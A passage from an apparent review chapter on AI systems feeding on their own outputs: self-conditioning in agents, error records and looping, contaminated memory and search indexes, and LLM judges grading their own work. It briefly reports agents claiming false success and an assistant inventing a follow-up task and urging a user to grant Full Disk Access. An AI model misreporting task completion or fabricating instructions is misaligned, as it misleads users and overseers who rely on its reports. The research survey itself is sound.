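Checking a summary's claims against its source cannot catch most omissions, because a missing fact produces no claim to check. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) observe in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that the source may support every sentence of a summary that still lacks a crucial condition. Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs on 500 pairs of clinical notes, with the notes in each pair identical except for one planted error. The judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was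 an omission, where chance would give 50%.

It helps to reverse the check, so that the judge first lists the facts in the source and then looks for each one in the summary. One version flagged 24.6% of notes with omissions and 2.7% of complete ones. A cheaper version with a single prompt flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both missed most of the flawed notes, and both struggled when the note mentioned the omitted fact in passing elsewhere. Fox and colleagues run such judges commercially, which makes this poor result more credible.

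The reversed check also requires a way to judge which facts matter. Two models grading the importance of the same clinical details agreed barely more often than chance until the researchers gave them written criteria. *OmitEHR* instead learns importance from the sentences clinicians included in past summaries, but few companies have a comparable archive.

Checking a summary against its source for lost or added content does not catch errors already in the source. For example, a summary can mislead by accurately repeating an abstract that overstates the paper's findings. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section.

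In a chain of summaries, the result of a check depends on which text the judge uses as the source. A judge that compares the Friday digest with the daily summaries will approve any invented detail that the digest repeats from them, so it needs to use the original conversations. Even then, it would miss the outdated meal allowance, because the assistant quoted €45 in those conversations.

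## Why agents copy their own earlier outputs

An agent that keeps its full history loses nothing to summarisation, but it also keeps its mistakes. Because models tend to continue a text in the way it began, a model makes more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors, an effect called self-conditioning. This failure is usually silent because a wrong step has the same form as a right one.

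### Past actions as examples

A language model learns to predict the next token of a text from the tokens before it. Most texts are consistent, so a good prediction often continues a pattern. If the first nine sums on a pupil's worksheet are wrong, the tenth probably is too. Engineers use this in few-shot prompting, where they put a few worked examples in the context for the model to follow.

An agent's history looks much like a set of worked examples because it contains a series of situations, each followed by the model's action. If the invented assistant has filed eight expense claims under "travel", its context is a good prompt for filing the ninth the same way, even if that claim is for a keyboard. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) describes this in Manus, a general-purpose agent that often fell into repeating similar actions when it reviewed a batch of 20 CVs.

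*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of copying in models' attention weights, which set how much each earlier token contributes when a model generates a new one. When generating the tenth token of a reply, for example, the models put unusually high weight on tokens near the tenth position of their previous replies. The total weight on their own replies also rose as the history grew, while the weight on incoming messages stayed about the same. Copying would produce this pattern, but attention weights can't prove that copying caused any particular error.

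### How far an agent would get with independent errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a simple formula that leaves copying out. Suppose each step is right with probability p, whatever happened before, and one wrong step ruins the task. The probability of completing t steps is then pᵗ. Setting this equal to a target success rate s and solving for t gives the horizon, the length of task the agent completes with probability s:

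H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 14 steps | 5 steps |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 23 steps |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 224 steps |

Small gains in per-step accuracy matter a great deal when accuracy is already high. Improving from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon ten times longer.

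Both assumptions can fail. An agent may notice a mistake and correct it, which lengthens the horizon, or its accuracy may fall as the task goes on, which shortens it. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) uses the formula to identify failures beyond those expected from ordinary accumulation. An agent that succeeds at 80% of single repairs should complete four independent ones 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. If it does so only 10% of the time, accumulation explains the drop from 80% to 41%, but the further drop to 10% needs another explanation.

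### A running sum with planted errors

Sinha and colleagues found such a gap in a very easy task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each five-letter word. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, without showing any working. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

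The accuracy of individual turns was falling. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the decline was not simply one wrong total making the later ones wrong. Two explanations remained. Long contexts might make models less accurate whatever they contain, or errors in the history might be causing new errors.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate than on the first turn, so length accounted for some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. The history was the same length each time, so the errors must have caused this further decline.

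Larger models handled long tasks better, but they were no better at handling earlier errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but became less accurate as more errors were planted in it. This makes sense if self-conditioning is a by-product of learning from examples, which larger models do better.

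Reasoning before answering helped. Qwen3 models that did so were about equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the history contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. A shorter context helped models that did not reason. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when the harness kept only the most recent turns. But this task requires only the latest total from earlier turns, and few real tasks need so little of their history.

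Asking models to recheck their totals on every turn worked less well. It helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed.

Sinha and colleagues also read another team's annotated records of failed agent runs. They estimate that 48% of the failures on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 20% on GAIA (general research questions) resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough because the researchers sorted the failures by hand and counted categories, such as overlong plans and misjudged progress, that can have other causes. Establishing whether an earlier error caused a later one requires editing the agent's history.

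### Whether newer models do the same

It is uncertain whether the strongest models of 2026 condition on their own errors. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published in October 2026, still used the same Qwen3 models as the running-sum experiment. The evidence on reasoning is better, and it suggests that reasoning does not fully prevent this conditioning.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models hard problems along with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. Most models did worse than when they were given no solution. On one set of 13 competition problems, one wrong solution reduced the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, from 52% to 19%. GPT-5, released in 2025, lost about six percentage points on two of the four sets of problems it attempted and barely changed on the other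 two.

Telling the model that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. In the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24, the new answers were closer in structure to the wrong solution than answers generated without a wrong solution in the prompt. So a model can be correctly told that an attempt failed and still generate something similar.

The results probably differ from those on the running sum because the models had to read different material. The old totals were answers to earlier turns, and a reasoning model could ignore them. In the later study, the wrong solution addressed the same problem, and the instructions required the model to examine it. Most of these solutions also came from other models, so the experiment mainly measures how errors in general influence a model. In one test, though, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers. Its accuracy fell from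 round to round, while a majority vote among independent answers improved.

Models released in 2026 still repeat themselves. With its full history in context, Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated an earlier tool call and got the same result in 21% of the runs Chen and colleagues recorded.

### Corrective gain

Errors that a tool reports should be easier to avoid than errors nobody has noticed. Suppose the assistant tries to file a claim dated "14 March", and the expense system returns an error message with the required date format, such as 2026-03-14. The harness appends the call and the error message to the context, which is supposed to make the model less likely to repeat the call.

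Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured whether this is true. Let C be the context before the attempt, a the failed call and e the error message. The corrective gain is the fall in the log-probability of generating a again:

G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C + a + e)

A negative gain means that the record made the call more likely. The gain was negative for all six models tested, which were all small (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters). It averaged −17.4, or about −1.03 per token of the call, so the record multiplied the probability of each token by e^1.03 ≈ 2.8 on average.

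Gumaan compared four candidate calls: the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of their total probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. The correct call also became more likely, because it usually differs from the failed one by a single name or value, but it gained much less.

The averages combine results that vary widely between models. Under greedy decoding, where a model always takes the most likely token, the models on average produced the exact failed call in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it. The three SmolLM2 models did so after the failure in 27% to 43% of cases, one Qwen model in 3%, and the other two models never. For those two, the record made the failed call more likely, but not the first choice.

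### Copying and meaning

The record of a failure puts the text of the call into the context, where the model can copy it, and it also states that the call failed. Gumaan separated these two influences with a neutral reply, n, which was "Call recorded." and said nothing about success or failure:

copying = log P(a | C + a + n) − log P(a | C)
meaning = log P(a | C + a + e) − log P(a | C + a + n)

The copying and meaning terms add up to −G. Copying averaged 14.5 and meaning 2.8, so the presence of the call's wording accounts for about 83% of the effect. The meaning term was slightly positive in this test, perhaps because the error messages mentioned the tool and the argument again. It should be negative, because an error message should discourage the call.

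A second test had three of the models repair programs using real Python error messages. Here the messages did make the models slightly less likely to repeat the failed code, but the tendency to copy it was stronger by a median ratio of about 61 to 1.

Within each family, the larger model copied less. A line fitted through all six models reaches a gain of zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan reports the figure mainly to warn against using it. These results don't establish that a large model reacts to a failed call in the same way.

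### Which remedies reduced repetition

Better error messages made little difference, as we would expect if copying causes most of the harm. Adding a hint with the correct usage or an instruction not to repeat failed calls barely changed the probability of repeating the call. Quoting the call in the error message made repetition slightly more likely. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. A bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well, so the improvement did not come from the wording of the description.

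Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, attempt 24 tasks on its own, with greedy decoding and at most six steps per task:

| What the harness did after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failed call | Runs that ended in repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error message | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Also told the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
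| Replaced the call with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Kept the call but blocked its exact text | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Used both the description and the block | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Deleted the call and the error message | 33% | 80% | 67% |

During generation, if the model has reproduced all but the last token of a failed call, the harness blocks that last token. In one run, the model responded by generating the same call with fragments of the error message added as an extra argument, which was no closer to working.

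Deleting the failure led to by far the most repetition, because it restores exactly the context that led to the failed call, and greedy decoding always produces the same output from the same context. The first failure in a run can't be a repeat, so a run with five failures has at most four repeats, and 80% is close to the highest rate possible.

None of the methods that clearly reduced repetition increased the number of tasks solved. The model was very weak, and 18% of its actions were ordinary prose where the harness required a call. The instruction not to repeat calls raised the number of tasks solved from 10 to 14, although its effect on repetition could have been due to chance. Gumaan offers no firm explanation. The table is good evidence about deletion under greedy decoding, but with only 24 tasks and one model, it is weak evidence about most other comparisons.

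### Whether to keep errors in the context

Engineers disagree about what an agent should do with its failed attempts. Ji recommends leaving them in the context, because a model that has no record of a failure cannot adapt to it. To discourage imitation, Manus varies the wording, order and format of the actions and results in its history. Leaving the history unedited also saves money, because providers charge less for text they have already processed, and editing an early part of the context forces them to reprocess everything after it. For the Claude model that Ji cites, cached text cost a tenth as much as uncached text. The advice comes from a team that rebuilt its agent four times, but it includes no measurements of how often the agent repeated its errors.

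Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, recommends clearing the context before every retry. In Yang's model, an attempt succeeds with probability p₀ if the context is clean and with a lower probability p₁ if it contains a failed attempt. The chance of success within K attempts is

p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹]

Yang applied this to a coding agent that solved 76.1% of tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts were independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three. The formula matches the actual 81.2% when p₁ is 11.3%, but a formula with one adjustable number can always be made to match one result. The same figures would arise without any contamination if the tasks that failed the first attempt were harder and each retry had an 11.3% chance of success.

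Yang's other data support the second explanation. Two agents that started every retry with a clean context also solved far fewer tasks than they would have if their attempts had been independent. One solved 33.2% of tasks on the first attempt and 49.5% within five, whereas independent attempts would have solved 86.7%.

Wan and colleagues provide better evidence for clearing. Whenever the history reached 12 rounds, their harness deleted all but the latest one. Averaged over eight kinds of task, scores rose for all three models they tested:

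| Model | Full history | Periodic clearing | Clearing with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

Summaries added nothing on average, which suggests that the benefit came from removing old text. But clearing did not help everywhere. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.0 on ALFWorld with its full history and 54.5 with clearing. The researchers also chose the best clearing schedule after trying several, which gave clearing an advantage over the full history.

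*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) found that restarting coding agents with a clean context changed how they failed but did not increase the number of tasks they completed.

### Conditions that may reconcile the findings

Differences in how the studies chose tokens explain much of the conflict. Gumaan used greedy decoding, so clearing the context led the agent to repeat the failed call. Wan and colleagues chose tokens with some randomness, so the agent could respond differently to the same context. They also cleared the context on a fixed schedule and kept the latest round, so the agent rarely returned to the exact context in which it had failed.

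Another difference is whether the model would have made the failed call anyway. In the corrective gain test, Gumaan created the failed calls by altering correct ones, and none of the six models would have chosen them under greedy decoding. A record of such a call could hardly make it less likely, but it could give the model something to copy. When an agent acts freely, it has just chosen the call that failed, so it already has a strong preference for that call, which a record can reduce. In the 24-task experiment, a record reduced repetition from 80% to 31%.

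Chen and colleagues' findings fit this account. At points where Qwen3-8B had repeated a call, they rebuilt the context in several ways and had the model choose again. It chose the call 74% of the time with the context from before it had first made the call, 17% with the earlier call and its result in the context, and 53% with that record deleted. A note that the call had been proposed but not carried out made no difference. A record of an earlier call can therefore make the model either more or less likely to make a call than it would otherwise be.

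Clearing the context is also riskier when an action has changed something outside it. If an agent has filed an expense claim for the wrong amount, deleting the record of the call leaves the claim in the expense system, and the agent may file a second one. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) states this result in its title. It notes that earlier tests of self-conditioning planted errors in the history but had no environment for those errors to affect. Clearing the context also leaves any copies of the error that the agent has saved to long-term memory.

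A harness can sometimes avoid the choice by keeping the information about a failure and removing the wording of the failed call. After the rejected claim, it could replace the call with a note that the date was in the wrong format and save the original in a log. Gumaan says the context must change after a failure, but the change must not be the failed action itself. Replacing the call should suit small models with greedy decoding best. For large models that reason before they act, Ji's advice may well be right, but nobody can tell from the published measurements.

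The harness can add a note about a failure only if something has reported it. When the assistant files a keyboard under "travel", the expense system accepts the claim, so the harness has no error to describe and no call to block. Varying the format or shortening the history could still weaken the pattern, because neither requires knowing which earlier actions were wrong.

### Agents that loop, and how DeLoop trains them

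An agent can also repeat itself without any call failing. Chen and colleagues define a loop as a tool call that the agent has made before, with the same arguments and the same result. A repeated call with a new result doesn't count, so an agent that checks several times whether a manager has approved a claim isn't necessarily looping. In one of their examples, an agent had to count groups of online servers on a grid. It searched three times for a server it had not yet visited and got the same location each time, because it never marked that server as visited. Every search worked as designed, so the loop would not raise the error rate.

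Most of their experiments used CodeGym, a set of programming puzzles that agents solve through many small tool calls. Summaries roughly doubled the share of runs in which Qwen3-8B looped. In all six models the researchers checked, looping runs failed more often than other runs. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48% of looping runs failed, compared with 12% of the others. Hard tasks could cause both the loops and the failures, so this gap does not show how much harm the loops do.

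The training method, DeLoop, uses the agent's own runs. Whenever a run contains a loop, code takes the repeated call as a bad example and the first later action that breaks the loop as a good one. In the server puzzle, the good example is the call that finally marks the server as visited. Training then makes the good action more likely relative to the bad one in the same context, a technique called direct preference optimisation. Nobody has to label the data or know whether the run solved its task. The results for three models, all working with summaries, were:

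| Model | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |

The smallest model became much cheaper to run but solved hardly any more tasks, so its loops mostly resulted from tasks it could not solve. The larger models' success rate rose by about seven percentage points, which suggests that loops had been using up steps that could have helped them solve tasks.

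Shorter runs offer fewer chances to loop, so an agent that gave up early would also lower its loop rate. Chen and colleagues checked for this on the 164 tasks that the trained 8B model answered fastest. It solved 30.1% of them in an average of 2.7 steps, while the untrained model needed an average of 13.0 to solve the same share. The researchers also trained the model on pairs of actions picked at random from its runs. Its loop rate on a separate set of tasks was then 69.5%, no better than the untrained model's 66.1%, so the benefit depends on training on the loops themselves.

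The gains were smaller elsewhere. A version of the 8B model trained on several kinds of task looped less in all four other environments in the main comparison. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, the loop rate fell from 73.7% to 40.9%, but the share of tasks solved also fell, from 7.0% to 5.8%.

A simpler alternative is to have the harness block any repeated call and return the earlier result with a warning. Counting only the calls that the harness ran, this cut the untrained 8B model's loop rate to 5.7%, slightly below the rate after training. But the model still tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the block, and it took almost as many steps as before. A dashboard that tracked only the calls that ran would miss these attempts and make the problem appear solved.

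## How stored outputs return as input through memory and search indexes

Self-conditioning ends when the harness clears the context, but a copy of the error may remain in a memory store or search index, where many systems save a model's notes, answers and documents. Weeks later, a search can return that copy to a model that can't distinguish it from an independent source.

### How one wrong answer becomes three sources

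Suppose the invented company saves its assistant's conversations in the document store, including the one that gave the meal allowance as €45. A model then writes an FAQ page from these conversations. The page and the Friday digest both repeat the figure, and both are saved in the store. Someone later replaces the old travel policy with the new one. When an employee next asks about meals, the system retrieves four chunks, three with the €45 figure and one with €55.

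Suppose each source is right with probability 0.8, only these two figures are possible, and neither is likelier at the outset. Each independent source then multiplies the odds of its figure by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If all four chunks are independent, the odds in favour of €45 are

4³ / 4 = 16 to 1

which is a probability of 94%. But the three texts come from a single answer, so they are right or wrong together and should count once. The odds are then 4 / 4, or even. This is false corroboration, and it makes the wrong figure look well supported after its original source has gone. If the search returned only three chunks, the new policy might not reach the model at all.

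### An alert in the chat history

A stored item can also mislead a model because it has the wrong label. Before Wu's assistant gave its unrequested security instructions, a watchdog, a script that checks whether other parts of the system are working, had sent an alert. The system saved the alert as an assistant message, the label used for the model's own replies. The model then replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert, and told the owner to give a scheduling program Full Disk Access, a macOS permission to read protected files.

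Weeks later, the lack of this permission turned out to have caused the 60-day backup failure. Wu still classes the reply as a fabrication because nothing in the context supported it. The coincidence would have made the fabrication harder to recognise, since anyone who checked the advice against the backup fault would have found it relevant.

### Agents that follow their own records

Some agents store records of past tasks, and the harness retrieves the most similar ones as examples for a new task. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three such agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to query hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output.

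Reusing a stored output helps if the output was right. To measure the harm from wrong ones, researchers gave a driving agent the examples it would normally retrieve, but replaced its past outputs in them with correct ones. The agent performed better with the corrected examples, and when it stored everything it did, the gap between the two versions widened as the run went on. Only the outputs in the examples differed, so errors in memory must have caused the gap.

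The researchers also compared rules for what to store. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly:

| What the harness added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the starting examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts approved by a language model | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts that matched the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

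Storing everything was worse than storing nothing, although the difference was negligible for network attacks. The last row is a proxy for careful human review, and few companies could afford to have someone check every task.

### Lessons that reproduce old errors

Agents can also store lessons drawn from their records, such as rules or summaries. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a wrong lesson could return after it is deleted, which the paper calls error reproduction. The lesson leads the agent to act wrongly, and the harness saves a record of those actions. After the lesson is deleted, a model looks for lessons in that record and generates the same one again.

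The researchers tested several memory designs with three open-weight models: Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B-it. The tasks came from ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science experiments. Each agent completed ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, updating its memory as it went, and then attempted separate test tasks with its memory frozen. The averages cover all nine combinations of model and benchmark:

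| What the agent stored | Test tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Records of past attempts | 53.5% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Records, with guidance discarded after each task | 59.9% |

The last design is the paper's own. Before each task, code chooses one of four ways to use the stored records, based on what worked for similar tasks:

- **Raw records** go into the context unchanged.
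- **Imitation guidance** describes patterns of action from successful attempts.
- **Strategic guidance** is a plan based on successful attempts.
- **Corrective guidance** lists mistakes to avoid, based on failed attempts.

When Qwen3-Coder-Next had to use the same kind of guidance for every task, strategic guidance worked best on ALFWorld and imitation worked best on WebShop.

Adding lessons to the records made agents worse in seven of the nine combinations, but agents with some form of memory nearly always beat those with none, so the paper's title is only partly right. The one exception was on ScienceWorld, where Llama-4-Scout completed 7.2% of tasks with records and lessons and 9.4% without memory.

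A more direct test compared discarding the same kind of guidance after the task with storing it for later. Discarding it worked better in all four settings. On ALFWorld, Llama-4-Scout completed 54.7% of tasks when it discarded the guidance. When it stored the guidance, it completed 26.7%, about the same as with no memory. Qwen3-Coder-Next's completion rate fell much less, from 96.0% to 92.7%.

These results show that storing lessons can do harm, but they don't establish that reproduced errors cause it. To look for reproduction, Wang and colleagues flagged any lesson whose retrieval was associated with a success rate at least five percentage points lower. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons derived from flagged lessons were more likely to be flagged themselves. This correlation could also arise if hard tasks tend to retrieve related lessons.

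Correct lessons stored in memory can help considerably. On 30 AppWorld tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without lessons, 40% with correct ones and 20% with wrong ones. With wrong lessons it therefore completed about one fewer task than with none, but the memory was frozen, so errors could not accumulate.

Checking lessons before storing them gave mixed results. When another model, GPT-5.5, vetted each lesson, the WebShop success rate of the lessons-only design rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. Adding vetted lessons permanently to the paper's own design lowered its rate from 56.0% to 44.0%, perhaps because a lesson that is sound for one task can be a distraction in another.

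### Whether retrievers prefer model-written text

A search index may also favour generated text over human text with the same content. Researchers reported this preference in 2024, and Xion and Nejdl reproduced it in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), using human passages and versions rewritten by Llama 2. All four retrievers they tested favoured the rewritten versions. But all four had been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions paired with passages people had marked as relevant.

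Retrievers without this training had no consistent preference. Contriever, for example, ranked the human version of the right passage first for 27.7% of questions about scientific claims, and the rewritten version first for 22.7%. After training on MS MARCO, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%, so its preference reversed. Training on model-written passages also led most retrievers to favour such text, which creates a second loop as generated text enters training data.

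Huang, Bi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), which tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured model-written text on every dataset, though nine of these 70 differences could be due to chance. General-purpose embedding models varied. BCE favoured human text on 12 datasets, while GTE favoured model-written text on 13. Keyword search has no uniform preference either, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

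Huang and colleagues trace retrievers' preference for model-written text to the style of their training examples. Passages marked as relevant tend to be more predictable to a language model than other passages, and to use slightly rarer words. Model-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to associate this style with relevance will also favour generated text.

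Xion and Nejdl found that retrievers scored the more predictable version of a passage higher only about half the time, as they would by chance. Huang and colleagues did find a link between predictability and score, but the correlations were tiny (0.02 to 0.03 in size). Predictability therefore explains at most a small part of the preference, though both studies support the view that training creates it. A company can't assume its own retriever has this preference, but it can test for it with pairs of matched passages.

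### What happens as generated text accumulates

Answers can stay accurate even as the share of generated text grows. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) made 67% of a document pool AI-written. Over 80% of the retrieved material was then AI-written, but answer accuracy stayed stable. *Spiral of Silence* (2024), an earlier experiment, also found that accuracy held steady as retrieval got worse. A dashboard that tracked only accuracy would not show that the answers had come to depend on generated sources.

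However, the variety of answers can fall sharply. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated a model that retrieves its own articles. In the most realistic version, the model answered a question ten times from retrieved passages, then expanded one answer into an article that joined the document pool. This repeated for up to 30 rounds.

Most of the questions asked for a comparison, such as which video games are the best. The researchers counted a question as collapsed when all ten answers named the same items. With GPT-5.2, the share of collapsed comparison questions rose from 7% in the first round to 74% at the end. When they repeated one question about popular streamers nine times, different names remained each time, so the apparent consensus was partly due to chance.

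The model cited its own articles far more often than their number would predict. In one comparison, the citation rate was 38.9% for its own articles, 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for human ones. Its own articles also answered the question more directly, but the gap remained among pages the model had given top marks for directness, organisation and relevance (38.2% against 13.3%). This resembles self-preference in LLM judges, but Druck and Smith could not tell whether the model favoured the articles for their style or because they agreed with the answer it would have given anyway.

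The simulations added no new human text, and adding it would probably slow the collapse. They measured agreement among answers, not accuracy, and most of the questions had no single right answer. Druck and Smith, who work for a marketing company, don't claim that commercial systems have already collapsed.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy for false corroboration is a **provenance field** that records who or what wrote each item, when, and from which sources. Code can then group retrieved chunks by origin and count each origin once, so the three texts with the €45 figure count as one. Wu's credibility labels provide some of this information, but labelling two texts "AI-written" doesn't show that they share a source. Every step also has to pass on the identifiers of its sources, and a weekly digest may have hundreds.

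A company can record the provenance of text its own pipeline produced. It would need an AI detector to identify generated text on web pages, and detectors make mistakes, especially with text from unfamiliar models. Druck and Smith point out that detectors would also miss an article that a person wrote from a chatbot's answer.

**Excluding generated text** from the index would have prevented the false corroboration, because only the new policy would have remained. But it would also remove useful material. Of the pages that ChatGPT cited for Druck and Smith's questions in June 2026, a detector classed 42.7% as at least partly AI-written. For agents, exclusion would remove the stored attempts that more than doubled the hospital agent's accuracy.

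**Down-weighting** is less drastic. Huang and colleagues calculated the average difference between the embeddings of model-written and human passages, then removed that component from every passage's embedding. Between 10% and 67% of the original preference for model-written passages remained, depending on the retriever. Changing the irrelevant examples used in training also reduced the preference, but made retrieval less accurate. Neither method would fully solve the company's problem, because its generated pages may rank highly simply because they answer the question directly.

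**Outcome checks before storage** suit tasks with a verifiable result, such as whether an expense claim exists. They are harder to apply to an answer about the meal allowance, and a weak check can make results worse. Xiong and colleagues tried deleting records that had repeatedly led to poor results. Accuracy on network attacks rose from 63.3% to 67.7% when they judged results against the known answers, but fell from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged them.

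The effectiveness of **expiry** depends on the rule. Deleting rarely retrieved records cut the hospital agent's memory from 1,012 records to 302 without reducing its accuracy. The same rule would keep the €45 answer, because staff often ask about meals. An age limit would eventually remove each copy, but by then the assistant may have generated a new one with a new date. To prevent this, each copy would have to expire with the policy it came from.

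## What goes wrong when a model grades its own work

A harness that keeps good outputs and discards bad ones needs a grader, and the cheapest one is often the model that produced the outputs. In an evaluation chain, an LLM judge may score answers from its own model or model family. This would happen if the invented company ran its assistant and nightly judge on the same model. In an agent loop, the agent grades itself when its final message reports whether the task is done.

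A model acting as a judge may rate its own outputs above equally good outputs by others, which is called self-preference. An agent may report that a task is done when the state of the system shows that it is not, which is called a false success.

### Why a 70% win rate proves nothing

Self-preference is the gap between the rating a judge gives its own outputs and the rating it gives other outputs of equal quality. Measuring it therefore requires an independent assessment of quality.

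Suppose the company compares its assistant with a rival on 100 questions. On each question exactly one of the two answers is right, and the assistant's is right 70 times. The judge runs on the same model as the assistant and picks the better answer. It might behave in any of these ways:

| Judge | Votes for the assistant when it is right (70 questions) | Votes for the assistant when it is wrong (30 questions) | Win rate | Gap | Wrong verdicts |
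|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0 | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 10 | 70% | 0 | 20 |
| C | 70 | 15 | 85% | 15 points | 15 |

Judge A picks its own model's answers 70% of the time and makes no mistakes. Judge B also picks its own model's answers 70% of the time, but only because its ten votes for wrong answers cancel out its ten votes against right ones. Judge C scores the assistant 15 points too high, and all its mistakes are on the 30 questions the assistant got wrong.

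Even judge C may not be favouring its own model. Those 30 questions are probably hard, and the judge might vote for any model's wrong answer to them half the time. Researchers took about two years to tell these two explanations apart.

### Recognition and familiarity

An early explanation for why models favour their own work was that they recognise their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then choose between their own summaries and those of another model or a person. The experiment had no human ratings, but the judges' scores contradicted one another. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summary a 60% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own a 55% chance. These add up to 115%, so at least one judge rates its own summary too highly.

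In one study, GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After extra training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%, and the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. The researchers also labelled each summary with the model that wrote it, then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled with their own name. The swap made no clear difference on the other set, and it made none for Llama 2.

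Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, added human verdicts from a public collection of chatbot comparisons. They defined bias as the difference between two rates of agreement:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people prefer that answer) − P(judge picks the other answer | people prefer the other)

When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94%). When they preferred the other answer, it agreed in 118 of 278 (42%). The difference between these rates gives a bias of 0.52, the highest of eight models. Three of the others had a negative bias.

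Wataoka and colleagues tried to explain the bias using perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. If the model gives every token in a text a probability of 25%, the perplexity is 1 / 0.25 = 4. More predictable text has lower perplexity, and a model's own outputs usually have low perplexity for that model. Most of the judges favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For four of the six judges in the main analysis, it made little difference whether the judge had generated the answer itself.

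This suggests that judges favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. A judge from another company could then have a similar bias if it learned from similar text. But Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias, so they could not test their explanation on it.

### When the judge's own answer is better

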